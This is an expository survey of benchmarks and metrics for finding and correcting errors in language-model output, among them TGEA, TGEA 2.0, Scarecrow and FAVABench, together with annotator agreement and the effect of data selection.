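# Benchmarks for finding, classifying, correcting and explaining errors in language-model text

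## The five tasks and how they are scored

A language model is a program that writes text by predicting the next word, using probabilities learned from very large amounts of existing writing. Its output is usually fluent but sometimes contains errors, such as a self-contradiction, a repeated phrase, a missing word or a description of something impossible. A benchmark for finding such errors consists of machine-written texts, human annotations of the mistakes in them, called gold labels, and a rule for comparing a system's answers with these labels.

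Some benchmarks only require a system to decide whether a text contains an error. The most complete ones also require it to identify the wrong words, classify the error, correct the text and explain why it is wrong. *TGEA* (He, Peng and colleagues, 2021) defined all five tasks on some 47,000 Chinese sentences from a single small language model, and annotators supplied the answers. *TGEA 2.0* (Ge, Zhao and colleagues, 2022) used about 196,000 sentences from four models and changed several of the tasks.

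The tasks developed from grammatical error correction, the older problem of correcting sentences written by people, mostly second-language learners. They use much of the same scoring and the same rule of changing as little as possible. He and colleagues found that the spelling and punctuation errors learners make are rare in machine text, where 19% of the errors violated common sense and another 10% broke the links between sentences or clauses.

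### One sentence, five answers

He and colleagues illustrate their scheme with the sentence "Japanese archery players won the championship in women's shot put competition" (their English translation).

In erroneous text detection, a system decides whether a sentence contains an error, as the example here does. In span location, it finds the error span, the stretch of words that is wrong. The annotators changed "archery players" to "shot putters", so the error span is "archery players". In TGEA, systems must also find the "associated span", the words most closely tied to the error, which here would be "shot put". Error type classification assigns the error to one category in a fixed list, the error taxonomy. TGEA's taxonomy has five broad types (inappropriate combination, missing words, redundancy, discourse errors and commonsense errors), which are divided into 24 subtypes. The annotators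 labelled the archery error "category mismatch", which is most likely a commonsense error in the five-way scheme that systems have to use.

The error correction task is to repair the sentence. Here, the corrected version is the same sentence with "shot putters" in it. The annotators had to make a minimal edit, the smallest change of wording that removes the error. The last task is to write a rationale, which explains the error. The annotators' rationale here is that shot put and archery belong to different categories.

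Ge and colleagues dropped the written rationale because it takes a long time to write, it introduces the annotator's bias, and plausible ones are hard for models to generate. They replaced it with the minimal set of error-related words (MiSEW), the fewest words from which a person can see the error and propose a reasonable correction without reading the rest of the text. The set always includes the error span, and removing any item hides the error. In the archers example, the set would probably be "archery players", "won" and "shot put".

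### The other way to repair it

Either half of the sentence could be wrong. Changing the event to the women's archery competition would be just as small an edit as changing the archers. He et al. recognised that the choice of span depends on the choice of correction, and told their annotators to prefer the first span where more than one would do, so "archery players" is the gold span. One could argue for the opposite rule, because a language model writes from left to right and there was nothing odd about Japanese archers winning a championship until the shot put was mentioned.

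A system that marks "shot put" as the error has found the same contradiction as the annotators, but it scores zero for location under every measure described below because its span shares no words with the gold span. If it then replaces "shot put" with "archery", the resulting sentence is good, but the system also scores zero for correction unless someone has recorded that repair as a second acceptable answer.

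### Precision, recall and F scores

Nearly all the scores start from three counts. A true positive (tp) is an item that both the system and the annotators marked. A false positive (fp) is one that only the system marked, and a false negative (fn) one that only the annotators marked. The items may be sentences, words, spans or edits, depending on the task. Precision P is the share of the system's marks that are right, and recall R is the share of the annotators' marks that the system found:

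$$P = \frac{tp}{tp+fp}, \qquad R = \frac{tp}{tp+fn}$$

F1 is the harmonic mean of the two, which stays close to the lower one:

$$F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P+R} = \frac{2\,tp}{2\,tp+fp+fn}$$

This formula leaves out true negatives (tn), the items that neither side marked. Accuracy, which is (tp + tn) divided by the number of items, counts them in full. If three words in a 40-word sentence are wrong, accuracy mostly measures how well a system leaves the other 37 alone. For this reason, *SHAM-Bench* (Huang and Lane, 2026) uses F1 as its main score. It is a collection of six datasets for marking hallucinations, which are statements that are false or that the available evidence does not support.

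For correction, researchers usually weight precision more heavily. The general form, as *Grammatical Error Correction Evaluation by Optimally Transporting Edit Representation* (2026) gives it, is

$$F_\beta = \frac{(1+\beta^2)\,PR}{\beta^2 P + R}$$

and β = 0.5 gives F0.5. A system with precision 0.8 and recall 0.4 has an F1 of 0.53 and an F0.5 of 0.67. Swap the two figures and F1 stays the same while F0.5 falls to 0.44. The usual argument, which *Neural Grammatical Error Correction for Romanian* (2026) repeats, is that a correction tool should propose a change only when it is quite sure, and that a missed error matters less than a wrong correction. That is reasonable for a learner's essay. It is less obviously right for someone who wants to know whether a machine's text is safe to use, since there a missed error may be the costly one.

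### Scoring the marked words

Token-level scoring treats every word (or word-piece, or character) as a separate item. The English version of the example has eleven words, two of which are in the gold span. Intersection-over-union (IoU), an alternative to F1, is the number of words that both sides marked divided by the number that at least one side marked.

$$\text{IoU} = \frac{tp}{tp+fp+fn}$$

The table gives scores for several possible answers to the archery sentence. Its last column uses exact matching, which compares whole spans and counts a span as a match only if it begins and ends where the gold span does.

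| Words the system marks | Precision | Recall | Token F1 | IoU | Exact span F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| archery players | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Japanese archery players | 0.67 | 1.00 | 0.80 | 0.67 | 0 |
| archery | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.67 | 0.50 | 0 |
| archery players; shot put | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.67 | 0.50 | 0.67 |
| every word | 0.18 | 1.00 | 0.31 | 0.18 | 0 |
| shot put | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

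A system that marks every word gets a token F1 of 0.31, even though it hasn't located the error. The system that identified the contradiction but marked the wrong part of it scores lower. If the target were the MiSEW suggested above, "shot put" would cover two of its five words and get an F1 of 0.57, so this kind of answer scores higher on the later dataset's task.

On a single text, F1 and IoU always rank two answers in the same order, because IoU = F1/(2 − F1), as *Measuring Agreement in Diagnostics* (Vanbelle, Hernandez Engelhart and Blix, 2025) shows. Averages over many texts can rank two systems differently. For example, a system that is perfect on one sentence and scores zero on the next averages 0.5 on both measures. A system with an F1 of 0.6 on both sentences has a higher average F1 but a lower average IoU, 0.43.

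Exact matching rejects a predicted span even if its boundary is off by one word, so some evaluations accept partial matches. *HiMATE* (2025), a system for judging machine translations, counts a predicted span as a hit if its overlap with the gold span makes up at least a set fraction of each. If that fraction is one half, "archery" and "Japanese archery players" are both hits. Marking the whole sentence is not a hit, because the gold span is only two of its 11 words.

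Belikova and Rykov (2026), in *Mycelium*, show how much the choice of metric matters. They took 154 English answers from language models, each marked by several annotators, and scored one annotator at a time as if that person were a system. The gold label was the set of words marked by a majority of the other annotators. The held-out annotator averaged 0.65 on character-level F1, 0.56 on IoU and only 0.29 on exact span F1. A model with an exact span F1 of 0.3 may therefore be doing as well as a person on that dataset.

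Belikova and Rykov propose another measure, Span Coverage F1, which accepts any predicted span that lies wholly inside a gold one. It would accept "archery" and reject "Japanese archery players". This makes sense if annotators tend to mark more text than necessary, but the measure is easy to exploit. When they cut predictions to a single character, about 3% of the gold text on average, Span Coverage F1 was a perfect 1.0, against 0.06 for character-level F1. Span Coverage F1 therefore needs to be reported with an overlap-based score.

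### Texts with nothing to find

If the model had written about shot putters in the first place, there would be no gold span, and a system that correctly marked nothing would have zero for all three counts. F1 and IoU would then be 0/0, so the benchmark designer has to choose a score for this case. The common choice is 1, which *REFIND at SemEval-2025 Task 3* (2025) uses for IoU and *Minimum Bayes Risk Decoding for Error Span Detection* (2025) uses for F1. Any mark on a clean text then lowers the score to 0, and the latter paper criticizes this because one stray character is penalized as much as a long passage. A similar problem arises in *Overview of SHROOM-Visions 2026* (Vázquez, Li and colleagues, 2026), which describes a contest in finding false statements about images. Its correlation score is undefined when either the system or the annotators have marked nothing, so in those cases the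 score depends on whether they agree that there is an error.

Under the convention, a system that never marks anything gets 1 on every clean text and 0 on the others, so it averages 1 − p, where p is the share of texts that contain an error (the prevalence). With the mix of sentences in TGEA 2.0, that would be 0.82. Ge and colleagues avoid the problem by running their word-marking tasks on erroneous sentences only, so those scores apply only when the erroneous sentences have already been correctly identified. Another solution is to add up the counts over the whole dataset before computing a single F1 (micro-averaging). Clean texts then need no convention and can only contribute false positives. *Beyond Prompts* (2026), a study of systems that judge translations, pools its counts this way because averaging text by text can inflate the scores of systems with low recall.

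### Types, corrections and rationales

Type classification has one right answer per error, so accuracy is the natural score. Its weakness is that a system can do fairly well by always naming the most common type. Macro-F1 guards against this. It computes F1 separately for each of the m types, treating that type as the positive class, and takes the plain average:

$$\text{Macro-}F_1 = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{j=1}^{m} F_1^{(j)}$$

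When one of five error types makes up 30% of the errors, a system that always names that type has an accuracy of 0.30 and a macro-F1 of 0.09. The two Chinese datasets define this task slightly differently. In the dataset by He and colleagues, the system is given only the erroneous text and must name its error type, while Ge and colleagues also provide the gold error span.

Correction scores compare edits, each consisting of a place in the sentence and a replacement. In the archery example, the gold edit replaces "archery players" with "shot putters". The strictest rule, from an early contest described in the survey *Chinese Grammatical Error Correction* (2025), requires the start, end and replacement text to be identical to the gold edit, so "shot put athletes" would fail. *The CoNLL-2013 Shared Task on Grammatical Error Correction* notes that a sentence often has several acceptable corrections,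 and it let the scorer accept alternative sets of gold edits. Later practice is to compare the output with each available reference and keep the best F0.5. With a second reference, the system that changed the shot put to archery would get credit, but annotators would have to be paid to write more than one correction.

He and colleagues used a standard edit-matching tool on whole sentences and reported F0.5. In their main setting, Ge and colleagues blanked out the gold error span and had the system fill the gap. Precision is the share of its replacement words that are correct, and recall compares the number of correct words with the number in the error span. The blank marks which end of the contradiction to repair, which removes the ambiguity about archery and shot put. Correction scores from the two datasets therefore cannot be compared to measure progress.

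Rationales are the hardest to score, since two good explanations may share few words. He and colleagues used three automatic measures to compare each rationale with the annotator's: BLEU, which counts short runs of words in common; ROUGE-L, which measures the longest sequence of words that both texts contain in the same order; and BERTScore, which compares numerical representations of the words' meanings. "An archer would not compete in the shot put" is a fair explanation of the error, but its BLEU score would be close to zero because the only run of words it shares with the annotator's rationale is "shot put".

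### Agreement between annotators

All these scores take the gold label as correct, so it matters how often two annotators would have given the same one. Raw agreement, the share of items on which they coincide, looks better than it should when errors are rare. Two people who each mark 5% of sentences at random will agree on 90.5% of them, almost always by both marking nothing. Cohen's kappa subtracts the agreement that chance would produce:

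$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}, \qquad p_e = ab + (1-a)(1-b)$$

Here p_o is the raw agreement, and a and b are the shares of items that the first and the second annotator mark. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement at chance level. It is lower than raw agreement whenever the annotators disagree on any item and chance agreement is above zero, because raw agreement minus kappa equals p_e(1 − p_o)/(1 − p_e).

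In a trial before the main annotation of TGEA, annotators agreed on whether a text was erroneous 87.5% of the time. Kappa, the fraction of the gap between chance and perfect agreement that they closed, was 0.62. These two figures imply a chance agreement of 67%, which is what two people would reach if each marked about a fifth of the texts as erroneous at random.

Chance agreement has no obvious definition for spans, and He and colleagues give no kappa for them. F1 can measure agreement instead. Vanbelle and colleagues point out that F1 equals "positive agreement", a long-standing measure of how far two raters coincide on the positive cases, and that it is the same whichever rater is treated as the system. Human agreement on spans can therefore be reported on the same scale as a model's score.

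### Scores for ignoring the text

A trivial baseline is the score of a rule that ignores the text altogether. Take N items with prevalence p. Marking every item as erroneous gives pN true positives, (1 − p)N false positives and no false negatives, hence a precision of p, a recall of 1 and

$$F_1 = \frac{2pN}{2pN + (1-p)N} = \frac{2p}{1+p}$$

If a share p of the items are positive, marking every item gives an F1 of 2p/(1 + p), while marking none gives an F1 of 0 and an accuracy of 1 − p. In TGEA 2.0, where p is 18.42%, marking every item reaches an F1 of 31.10% and marking none reaches an accuracy of 81.58%. Ge and colleagues report both figures alongside their models' results. For the MiSEW task, where 30.45% of the words in the test sentences are positive, the formula gives an F1 of 46.7% for marking every word, but they report 43.63%. This gap would be expected if they computed F1 for each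 sentence and averaged the scores, because 2p/(1 + p) flattens as p rises, so its average over varied sentences is lower than its value at the average p.

A system with no information also gets its best expected F1 by marking everything. Lipton, Elkan and Naryanaswamy (2014), in *Thresholding Classifiers to Maximize F1 Score*, proved that its expected F1 rises with every further item it marks. They also showed that a system whose probabilities are accurate gets its best F1 by marking every item whose probability of error is at least half of that best F1. If its best F1 is 0.4, it should mark any sentence with at least a one-in-five chance of being wrong, so a system tuned for F1 will mark many sentences that it rates as probably fine.

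An F1 score means little without the prevalence of errors, which varies widely between datasets. In Huang and Lane's collection, hallucinated words make up 3% of one set of summaries and 46.6% of another. Marking every word as hallucinated would give an F1 of roughly 0.06 on the first set and 0.64 on the second. A detector with an F1 of 0.5 would therefore be far above this baseline on the first set but below it on the second.

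## Corpora in which people marked the errors models made

How common errors are in a corpus depends partly on how its makers collected the text. He and colleagues chose prompts that would produce plenty of errors to annotate. They generated the text with NEZHA-Gen, a small Chinese model of the same kind as OpenAI's GPT-2 but trained on Chinese Wikipedia and news. Because the model wrote well when prompted with common words, they ranked the nouns in two million sentences of its training data by frequency and used the middle fifth as prompts.

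NEZHA-Gen picked each next word at random from the k most likely candidates, and k affects which errors appear. In a trial on 500 examples, more than 95% of the errors were redundancies when the model always took the most likely word (k = 1). The share fell to 37% at k = 5, and above k = 30 many sentences made no sense. He and colleagues chose k = 30. They also dropped texts that had 15 characters or fewer or were less than 70% Chinese characters.

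### Five stages of annotation

Two hundred people tried out as annotators, and 20 passed. Those 20 first decided whether each text contained an error. If it did, they marked the error span and the associated span, corrected the error with a minimal edit, chose its type and subtype, and wrote a rationale.

An error's type is assigned after the correction, so it can depend on which correction the annotator thought of. For example, He and colleagues class "Here, many journalists and tourists are taking part in" as missing an object, and the correction adds "activities". In the Chinese original, deleting the verb works just as well and gives "Here there are many journalists and tourists". With that correction, the error would be a redundancy.

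Annotators could discard a text that was ambiguous and hard to correct, and they removed any text with more than four errors. In all, they discarded 4,291 texts, which is 8.36% of the original 51,349 and about 26% of the ones with errors. He and colleagues mistakenly describe this as 8.36% of the erroneous texts. Of the remaining 47,058 texts, 12,176 (25.9%) have errors, and most of these (86%) have only one. An average text is 26 words long, with three words in the error span and four in the associated span, and the two spans are about seven words apart.

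### Five types and 24 subtypes

He and colleagues designed their taxonomy with a linguist's help. They wanted nearly every error to fit a type (coverage), no two types to overlap (exclusiveness), and annotators to find the scheme easy to use (easiness). The table lists the types and each one's share of all errors. TGEA 2.0 uses the same types, and its shares come from *TGEA 2.0 Supplementary Materials* (2022).

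| Type | Subtypes | Example, with the correction in parentheses | TGEA | TGEA 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inappropriate combination | subject–predicate, predicate–object, subject–object, modifier, function word | "The doctor removed Liu Li's surgery (tumor)" | 25.2% | 26.8% |
| Missing words | subject, predicate, object, modifier, function word | "promoting socialist material civilization and spiritual (civilization)" | 8.0% | 19.5% |
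| Redundancy | subject, predicate, object, modifier, function word | "all those who care about care about children's growth" (delete one "care about") | 31.6% | 23.0% |
| Discourse error | coreference | "the marriage got worse. But when she (it) changed, she had to adjust" | 10.5% | 4.8% |
| Commonsense error | space, time, number, motivation, emotional reactions, causation, taxonomy, behaviors | "Soy sauce (peanut oil) is a kind of vegetable oil" | 19.0% | 26.0% |
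| Other | none | none | 5.7% | not used |

The error types cover most cases, since annotators put only 5.7% of errors under "other", but they are less clearly separated from each other. The soy sauce sentence is a commonsense error in TGEA, under the subtype "taxonomy", while "Grape skins are generally ripe apple skins" is an inappropriate combination of subject and object in TGEA 2.0. Both sentences put a thing in the wrong category, and it's hard to see why they belong to different types. A system that mixes up these two types may still have understood the sentence.

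### What TGEA 2.0 changed

Ge and colleagues generated text with four models: NEZHA-Gen again, with 110 million parameters (the numbers a model learns in training); a Chinese GPT-2, with 1.5 billion; and PanGu-α and CPM, with 2.6 billion each. They drew the prompts from six million sentences of news, Wikipedia and web fiction. Each prompt was a noun, a phrase or a whole sentence.

Ge and colleagues also wanted the models to make errors. In a pilot, each model continued 40 phrases, 40 nouns and 40 sentences, giving 160 texts for each kind of prompt. Phrases led to 66 erroneous texts, nouns to 59 and sentences to 56, so the researchers made half of their prompts phrases, 30% nouns and 20% sentences. With so few texts, differences this small could easily be chance, and the mix may have provoked few extra errors. Their sampling choices worked against their aim, because for each model they picked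 the settings that produced the fewest erroneous texts, and they added a penalty for repeating words.

The four models wrote 200,000 paragraphs. Ge and colleagues kept only the first usable sentence of each, because whole paragraphs were too long for annotators to assess. Annotators who couldn't judge a sentence without its context could "imagine" one, which was meant to reduce the number of correct sentences marked as wrong. The finished corpus has 195,629 sentences, of which 36,023 (18.4%) are erroneous, with 42,067 error spans. Annotation cost 0.3 yuan per correct sentence and 1.8 yuan per erroneous one, or about 113,000 yuan in total.

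NEZHA-Gen wrote text for both datasets, so the differences in its results show the effect of the procedure, not of a better or larger model. Errors appeared in 25.9% of its texts in TGEA and 18.6% in TGEA 2.0. Redundancies fell from 32% to 21% of its errors and discourse errors from 10% to 5%, while missing words rose from 8% to 16%. Ge and colleagues attribute the drop in redundancies to random sampling and the repetition penalty, but TGEA also sampled at random, so the penalty is the more likely cause. Discourse errors probably fell because the text was cut to one sentence. The rise in missing words is harder to explain, but some of the "missing" subjects may have been in sentence prompts, which Ge and colleagues removed before annotation.

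Ge and colleagues also conclude that commonsense errors are more likely in small models. These errors make up 29% of all errors for GPT-2 and 27% for NEZHA-Gen, against 24% for each of the larger models, CPM and PanGu-α. But the models' overall error rates differ: CPM got 22.1% of its sentences wrong and GPT-2 only 14.9%. Multiplying each model's error rate by its share of commonsense errors gives roughly 5.4 commonsense errors per hundred sentences for CPM and 4.3 for GPT-2, so the larger model made more of them. They suggest that sentence length affects the overall error rate more than model size does. CPM wrote the longest sentences and GPT-2 the shortest, but NEZHA-Gen wrote shorter sentences than PanGu-α and made errors in a larger share of them.

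### The minimal set of error-related words

Every error span in TGEA 2.0 has a MiSEW, a set that must meet three principles from Ge and colleagues: it is enough to reveal and correct the error, none of its items can be left out, and it includes the error span.

In the main example, a school prints a list of 18 dismissed students and blacklists 15 of them, and then "the remaining 11" resign. The error span is "11", which the annotator corrected to 3, and the MiSEW is "18", "15", "remaining" and "11". Another error in the same sentence is that students cannot resign, and its MiSEW is "undergraduates" and "resigned". The average MiSEW has 3.4 items and covers about a quarter of the characters in the sentence.

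Some of the published sets violate the principles. One sentence describes a township with nine villages in all, five of them natural and two artificial. Its MiSEW is "9", "5" and "2", but a reader can't find an error in those numbers without knowing that nine is the total. Another set is "Avatar" and "environment of the earth", and only a reader who knows that the film takes place on another planet would recognize the error. Ge and colleagues used software to check that the sets contain the error span. The other two principles depend on what a reader knows, so two careful annotators could reasonably produce different sets.

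### Scarecrow: what lay readers notice

The best-known English counterpart is Scarecrow, which Dou, Forbes and colleagues (2021) present in *Is GPT-3 Text Indistinguishable from Human Text?* They started with a rough list of error types and refined it based on what ordinary readers noticed. Thirty crowd workers made 750 annotations of 60 paragraphs before they finalized the list.

The prompts are the opening sentences of news articles from January 2020. Each continuation is a paragraph of 80 to 145 tokens (words and punctuation marks). Some are the journalist's own, for comparison, and the rest are by four models: GPT-2 Small, GPT-2 XL, Grover (the same size as GPT-2 XL but trained on news) and GPT-3 (175 billion parameters). Annotators saw the prompt but did not know whether a person or a model had written the continuation. They marked the smallest span that contained a problem, gave it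 one of ten types and a severity from 1 to 3, and explained it in a sentence or so. For a repetition or a self-contradiction, they also marked the antecedent, the earlier words that the text repeats or contradicts. The antecedent is similar to TGEA's associated span.

The ten types form three groups:

- Language errors are grammar and usage, off-prompt (the text leaves or contradicts the prompt), redundant, self-contradiction and incoherent.
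- Factual errors are bad math, encyclopedic (a fact the annotator knows to be wrong) and commonsense.
- Reader issues are technical jargon and "needs Google", for claims that a reader would have to look up. These are not necessarily errors.

Ten people annotated each paragraph. Pilot studies had shown that a single annotator missed most of the problems, although most of what they marked was a real problem. Each annotation cost $3.50, so a paragraph cost $35. The corpus has 1,308 paragraphs and 41,862 marked spans.

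Annotators each marked an average of 2.9 spans in a paragraph written by a journalist, 3.0 in one by GPT-3 with the same sampling settings as the other models, and 4.6 in one by GPT-2 Small. The journalists' paragraphs had the most reader issues, which are not actual errors, so the gap in errors is wider than the gap in marked spans. TGEA and TGEA 2.0 include no human-written text, so there is no way to tell how many newspaper sentences their annotators would have called erroneous.

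Dou and colleagues found that encyclopedic, commonsense and incoherent errors became rarer as models grew, while grammar, off-prompt and math errors stopped declining before GPT-3. Self-contradiction followed neither pattern. GPT-2 Small rarely contradicted itself, apparently because its text was too incoherent to contain two conflicting claims. Sampling settings mattered as much as size. When GPT-3 always chose the most likely word, its text had more errors than GPT-2 XL's. Adding a penalty on repeated words reduced GPT-3's errors to about the level of the human text.

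### FAVABench: factual errors in chatbot answers

FAVABench covers only factual errors. To build it, Mishra, Asai and colleagues (*Fine-grained Hallucination Detection and Editing for Language Models*, 2024) gave 200 questions and instructions, most of which require factual knowledge, to ChatGPT (the March 2023 version of GPT-3.5) and two sizes of Meta's Llama 2 chat model. Students checked the answers against Wikipedia and Google results, spending about ten minutes on each. The corpus has around 1,000 annotated passages.

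There are six types of error, which Mishra and colleagues illustrate with the footballer Lionel Messi:

| Type | Definition | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Entity | one wrong name, date or similar item | a wrong day in his date of birth |
| Relation | a wrong verb, preposition or adjective | Messi "acquired" the club PSG |
| Sentence | evidence contradicts the whole statement | he was never captain of Argentina |
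| Invented | the thing described does not exist | his "famous airplane kick" |
| Subjective | an opinion stated as fact | he is the best player in the world |
| Unverifiable | no evidence for or against | he enjoys singing to his family |

Minimal edits suit only the errors in the first two rows. For the other four, an editor may have to delete the whole statement, because changing a few words will not make it true.

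Mishra and colleagues found at least one error in 60% to 70% of each model's answers, but they give conflicting figures for the types of error. The main text of their paper reports that entity errors make up 48.3% of the total, while a table in the appendix puts them at 28.4%, with 40.3% unverifiable and 20.2% subjective. They do not explain the difference. If the appendix is right, about 60% of the marked errors are unverifiable or subjective statements that nobody has shown to be false.

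### What each taxonomy can express

The definitions make it possible to work out how each scheme would treat the same fault.

| Fault | TGEA and TGEA 2.0 | Scarecrow | FAVABench |
|---|---|---|---|
| A clause appears twice | redundancy | redundant | no type |
| A verb is missing | missing words | grammar and usage | no type |
| Soy sauce is a vegetable oil | commonsense | commonsense | out of scope |
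| A footballer's birthday is wrong by some days | no type of its own | encyclopedic or needs Google | entity |
| The text abandons the topic of the prompt | no type | off-prompt | no type |
| A private detail that nobody can check | no type | needs Google | unverifiable |
| An opinion stated as fact | no type | no type | subjective |

The Chinese taxonomy is the most detailed on grammar, and it can record which part of a sentence is missing or superfluous. It has no category for fluent, plausible falsehoods. Annotators judged each text by itself, so they would have accepted most false dates and names unless the rest of the text contradicted them. They did mark a few factual errors as commonsense errors. For example, one TGEA sentence calls China and the United States close neighbors, and the annotator changed this to "friends".

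FAVABench has the reverse limitation, since Mishra and colleagues leave out errors of common sense, arithmetic and logic, which include many of the faults that the other schemes were built to catch. Scarecrow covers the widest range of errors, but its annotators were told not to look anything up. They marked some spans "needs Google" without judging them right or wrong, and these make up 34% of all the marked spans, according to *TGEA 2.0 Supplementary Materials*.

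These differences make it risky to compare error distributions between corpora. Commonsense errors account for 26% of the errors in TGEA 2.0 and 2.5% of the spans in Scarecrow. Part of the gap could come from the models, but Scarecrow's labels also include "needs Google", "incoherent" and "off-prompt", which give annotators many alternatives to the commonsense label and add many spans that TGEA's annotators would have left unmarked.

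### What selection does to the data

The share of erroneous sentences in either Chinese dataset depends on the prompts, the sampling settings and what the annotators discarded, so it is not an estimate of how often the models make errors in ordinary use. If He and colleagues had kept the 4,291 discarded texts, 32% of their corpus would be erroneous instead of 26%, and a system that marks every text as erroneous would have an F1 of 0.49 instead of 0.41.

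Discarding texts that were hard to correct also means that every error left in TGEA has a small repair that an annotator could find. The badly garbled texts are gone, along with many whose intended meaning was unclear. Scores on TGEA for locating and correcting errors therefore describe only the three-quarters of erroneous texts that were easier to correct. The problem is smaller in TGEA 2.0. Ge and colleagues had the same rule, but they began with 200,000 paragraphs and ended with 195,629 sentences, so they lost at most 2.2% for any reason. Scarecrow keeps garbled and unclear passages and labels them incoherent.

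TGEA 2.0 cuts each paragraph to one sentence, which removes any error that spans two sentences, such as giving a man's age as 40 and then as 52, drifting off the subject, or repeating the opening line at the end. Annotators may also imagine a context for the sentence, which can hide errors too, since an odd sentence can often be right in some story. This rule helps avoid false alarms, especially when a third of the source material is web fiction, but it means that a "correct" label only shows that the sentence could be correct in some context.

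The most obvious problem with using these corpora now is that old models generated their text. The four models in TGEA 2.0 date from 2019 to 2021, and the largest has 2.6 billion parameters. Current models seldom leave out a verb or repeat a clause by accident, yet grammatical faults of this kind make up 69% of the errors in TGEA 2.0. A detector that does well on this corpus has mostly learned to catch mistakes that have become rare. The commonsense errors may be less outdated, though it's not clear how many of them a current Chinese model would still make.

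### Corpora of 2025 and 2026

In newer corpora, annotators mostly judge whether claims are true or supported, and pay little attention to grammar. *HalluTruthQA-4K* (Bekhouche, Bouchekif and colleagues, 2026) describes the corpus that comes closest to the full set of TGEA tasks. It contains 4,000 Arabic answers to questions on Islamic knowledge, history, science and geography, all generated by Fanar-1-9B-Instruct, a fairly small model specializing in Arabic. Experts found errors in 1,789 of the answers (44.7%) and marked 2,419 spans, each with a written explanation that gives the correct fact where there is one.

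Its rule is that spans should be "minimal but complete", with enough text to identify the error and no unrelated correct content. An answer whose main point is right still counts as wrong if a supporting date or quotation is false. If a whole answer is nonsense or irrelevant, the annotators mark all of it, so the corpus keeps the kind of case that TGEA discarded. The number of error spans varies by subject, averaging 1.7 in erroneous geography answers and 1.1 in erroneous history answers.

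*Where Do Deep-Research Agents Go Wrong?* (Wang, Feng and colleagues, 2026) covers stronger models and longer tasks. GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5 each carried out 465 research tasks in both of two software frameworks for searching the web and calling tools, for a total of 2,790 runs. Two language models flagged possible errors in each run, and human experts checked, revised and added to them. In this paper, a "span" is a whole stretch of work, such as one round of searching or checking.

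At least one error appears in 67.7% of the runs, and in 36.9% of the runs that ended with the right answer. The taxonomy groups 18 faults in handling evidence and instructions into six families. The most common fault is an evidence gap, where the agent relies on a claim it has not established. Others include ignoring a condition in the question and settling on a candidate answer too early. Runs with an evidence gap fail less often than runs with several of the rarer faults, such as skipping a check. An abandoned search or a tentative guess counts as an error only if the agent later relies on it.

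Wang and colleagues kept 1,000 of the 1,890 runs with errors for their benchmark, choosing those with clear error boundaries and proof of the error in the log. They left out the other 890 (47%), a larger share than TGEA's annotators discarded.

The unit and the error types change again for other kinds of output. In *CoHalLo* (2025), six models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, each gave five answers to 500 programming problems, and annotators marked the faulty lines of code in 6,683 of the answers. They sorted the faults into seven broad types and 13 narrower ones. For descriptions of images, *Vroom-Vroom at SHROOM-Visions* (2026) reports that two types, invention and mischaracterization, make up 80–88% of the errors. The worst tenth of the responses contains more than half of all the characters marked as wrong. In *Measuring AI "Slop" in Text* (2025), five professional copy-editors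 marked words and phrases that made machine-written news articles and answers read like "slop", so the marked text may be accurate.

Some factual errors do not fit into a span. *MedHal-Loc* (2026) looked at 40 false medical answers from the MedHallu dataset. Most reversed the conclusion of the source. One stated that in a knee replacement, the type of shin component has no significant effect on alignment and the design of the thigh component is decisive. The source had found the opposite. Such a sentence has no single wrong word to mark. Three language models marked spans in these answers and largely agreed, but a human expert who checked 18 of the spans fully accepted only one. FAVABench has a category for this kind of error, "sentence", whereas a minimal-edit rule would push annotators to insert or delete a "not" and mark that as the error.

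The list of types can also influence which errors people find. *An Expert Schema for Evaluating Large Language Model Errors in Scholarly Question-Answering* (2026) reports a test in which ten experts first looked for errors in a system's answers without a list. Only one to three of them mentioned any given type of hallucination. One noticed a false citation by chance, because the system had got that expert's name wrong. When the experts went through the answers again with a checklist, five of them found false citation details. TGEA's annotators looked for missing objects and redundant modifiers, while annotators with a newer list look for unsupported claims. Some of the change in recorded errors since 2021 probably comes from the different lists rather than from the models.

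## How far annotators agree, and how many labels are wrong

Annotators disagree even when they use the same list of error types. They agree most on whether a text contains an error and much less on which words are wrong.

### Whether, where and what kind

He and colleagues divided the 20 annotators who had passed their trial into two groups and gave both groups the same 500 texts. Mishra and colleagues had two people annotate each answer in FAVABench. The table shows how often the annotators agreed.

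| Dataset | Is there an error? | Which words? | Which type? |
|---|---|---|---|
| TGEA | 87.5% (kappa 0.62) | 51.2% | 73.3% (kappa 0.56) |
| FAVABench | 75.1% | no figure | 60.3% |

TGEA's percentages are raw agreement, not corrected for chance. The 51.2% for words covers error spans and associated spans together, so agreement on the error spans alone may have been higher. Chance probably explains little of the 51.2%, since two people who each marked a few words at random in a 26-word text would rarely pick the same ones.

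Correcting for chance narrows the gap between agreement on error types and agreement on detection from 14 points to six. The kappa for types implies that annotators would agree by chance 40% of the time. With the mix of types in the finished corpus, chance agreement would be about 22% and kappa would be higher, at about 0.66. So the errors in the 500 trial texts were probably concentrated in fewer types.

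It's unclear whether the FAVABench figures are Cohen's kappa or raw agreement. Mishra and colleagues write that they calculated kappa, but they describe the results as percentages of agreement. A kappa of 0.75 would be better than anything in TGEA's trial. Raw agreement of 75.1% could be weak, since it would correspond to a kappa of 0.34 if each annotator marked a quarter of the sentences. Mishra and colleagues consider span labels subjective, so they score systems by sentence.

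For TGEA 2.0, Ge and colleagues report annotators' scores during training. These scores are neither raw agreement nor kappa. The annotators trained on batches of 50, 150 and 800 texts. On the last batch, they reached 76.0% accuracy in detecting errors, an F1 of 0.90 in locating them, 88.4% accuracy on the five broad types and 72.1% on the subtypes. Their F1 for the MiSEW was 0.77.

Detection was worse than location here, whereas in TGEA it was better. This is probably because the annotators only had to locate errors in texts that contained one. Between the first batch and the last, the location score rose from 0.60 to 0.90, while the detection score rose only from 66.9% to 76.0%. People seem to learn the rules for placing a span more easily than they learn to notice an error.

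Some types of error cause far more disagreement than others, so a single agreement figure for a whole taxonomy can hide large differences. In *Cross-Domain, Multi-Task Data-to-Text Generation without In-Domain Training Data*, Song, Efimov-Zhang and Gardent (2026) had three people check 240 texts that models had written from structured data such as weather records. Their agreement, measured with Krippendorff's alpha (which corrects for chance like kappa but works for any number of annotators), was 0.81 for incorrect facts. It was much lower for misleading statements and for statements that nobody could check against the data, and in places it was negative, which means less agreement than chance would produce.

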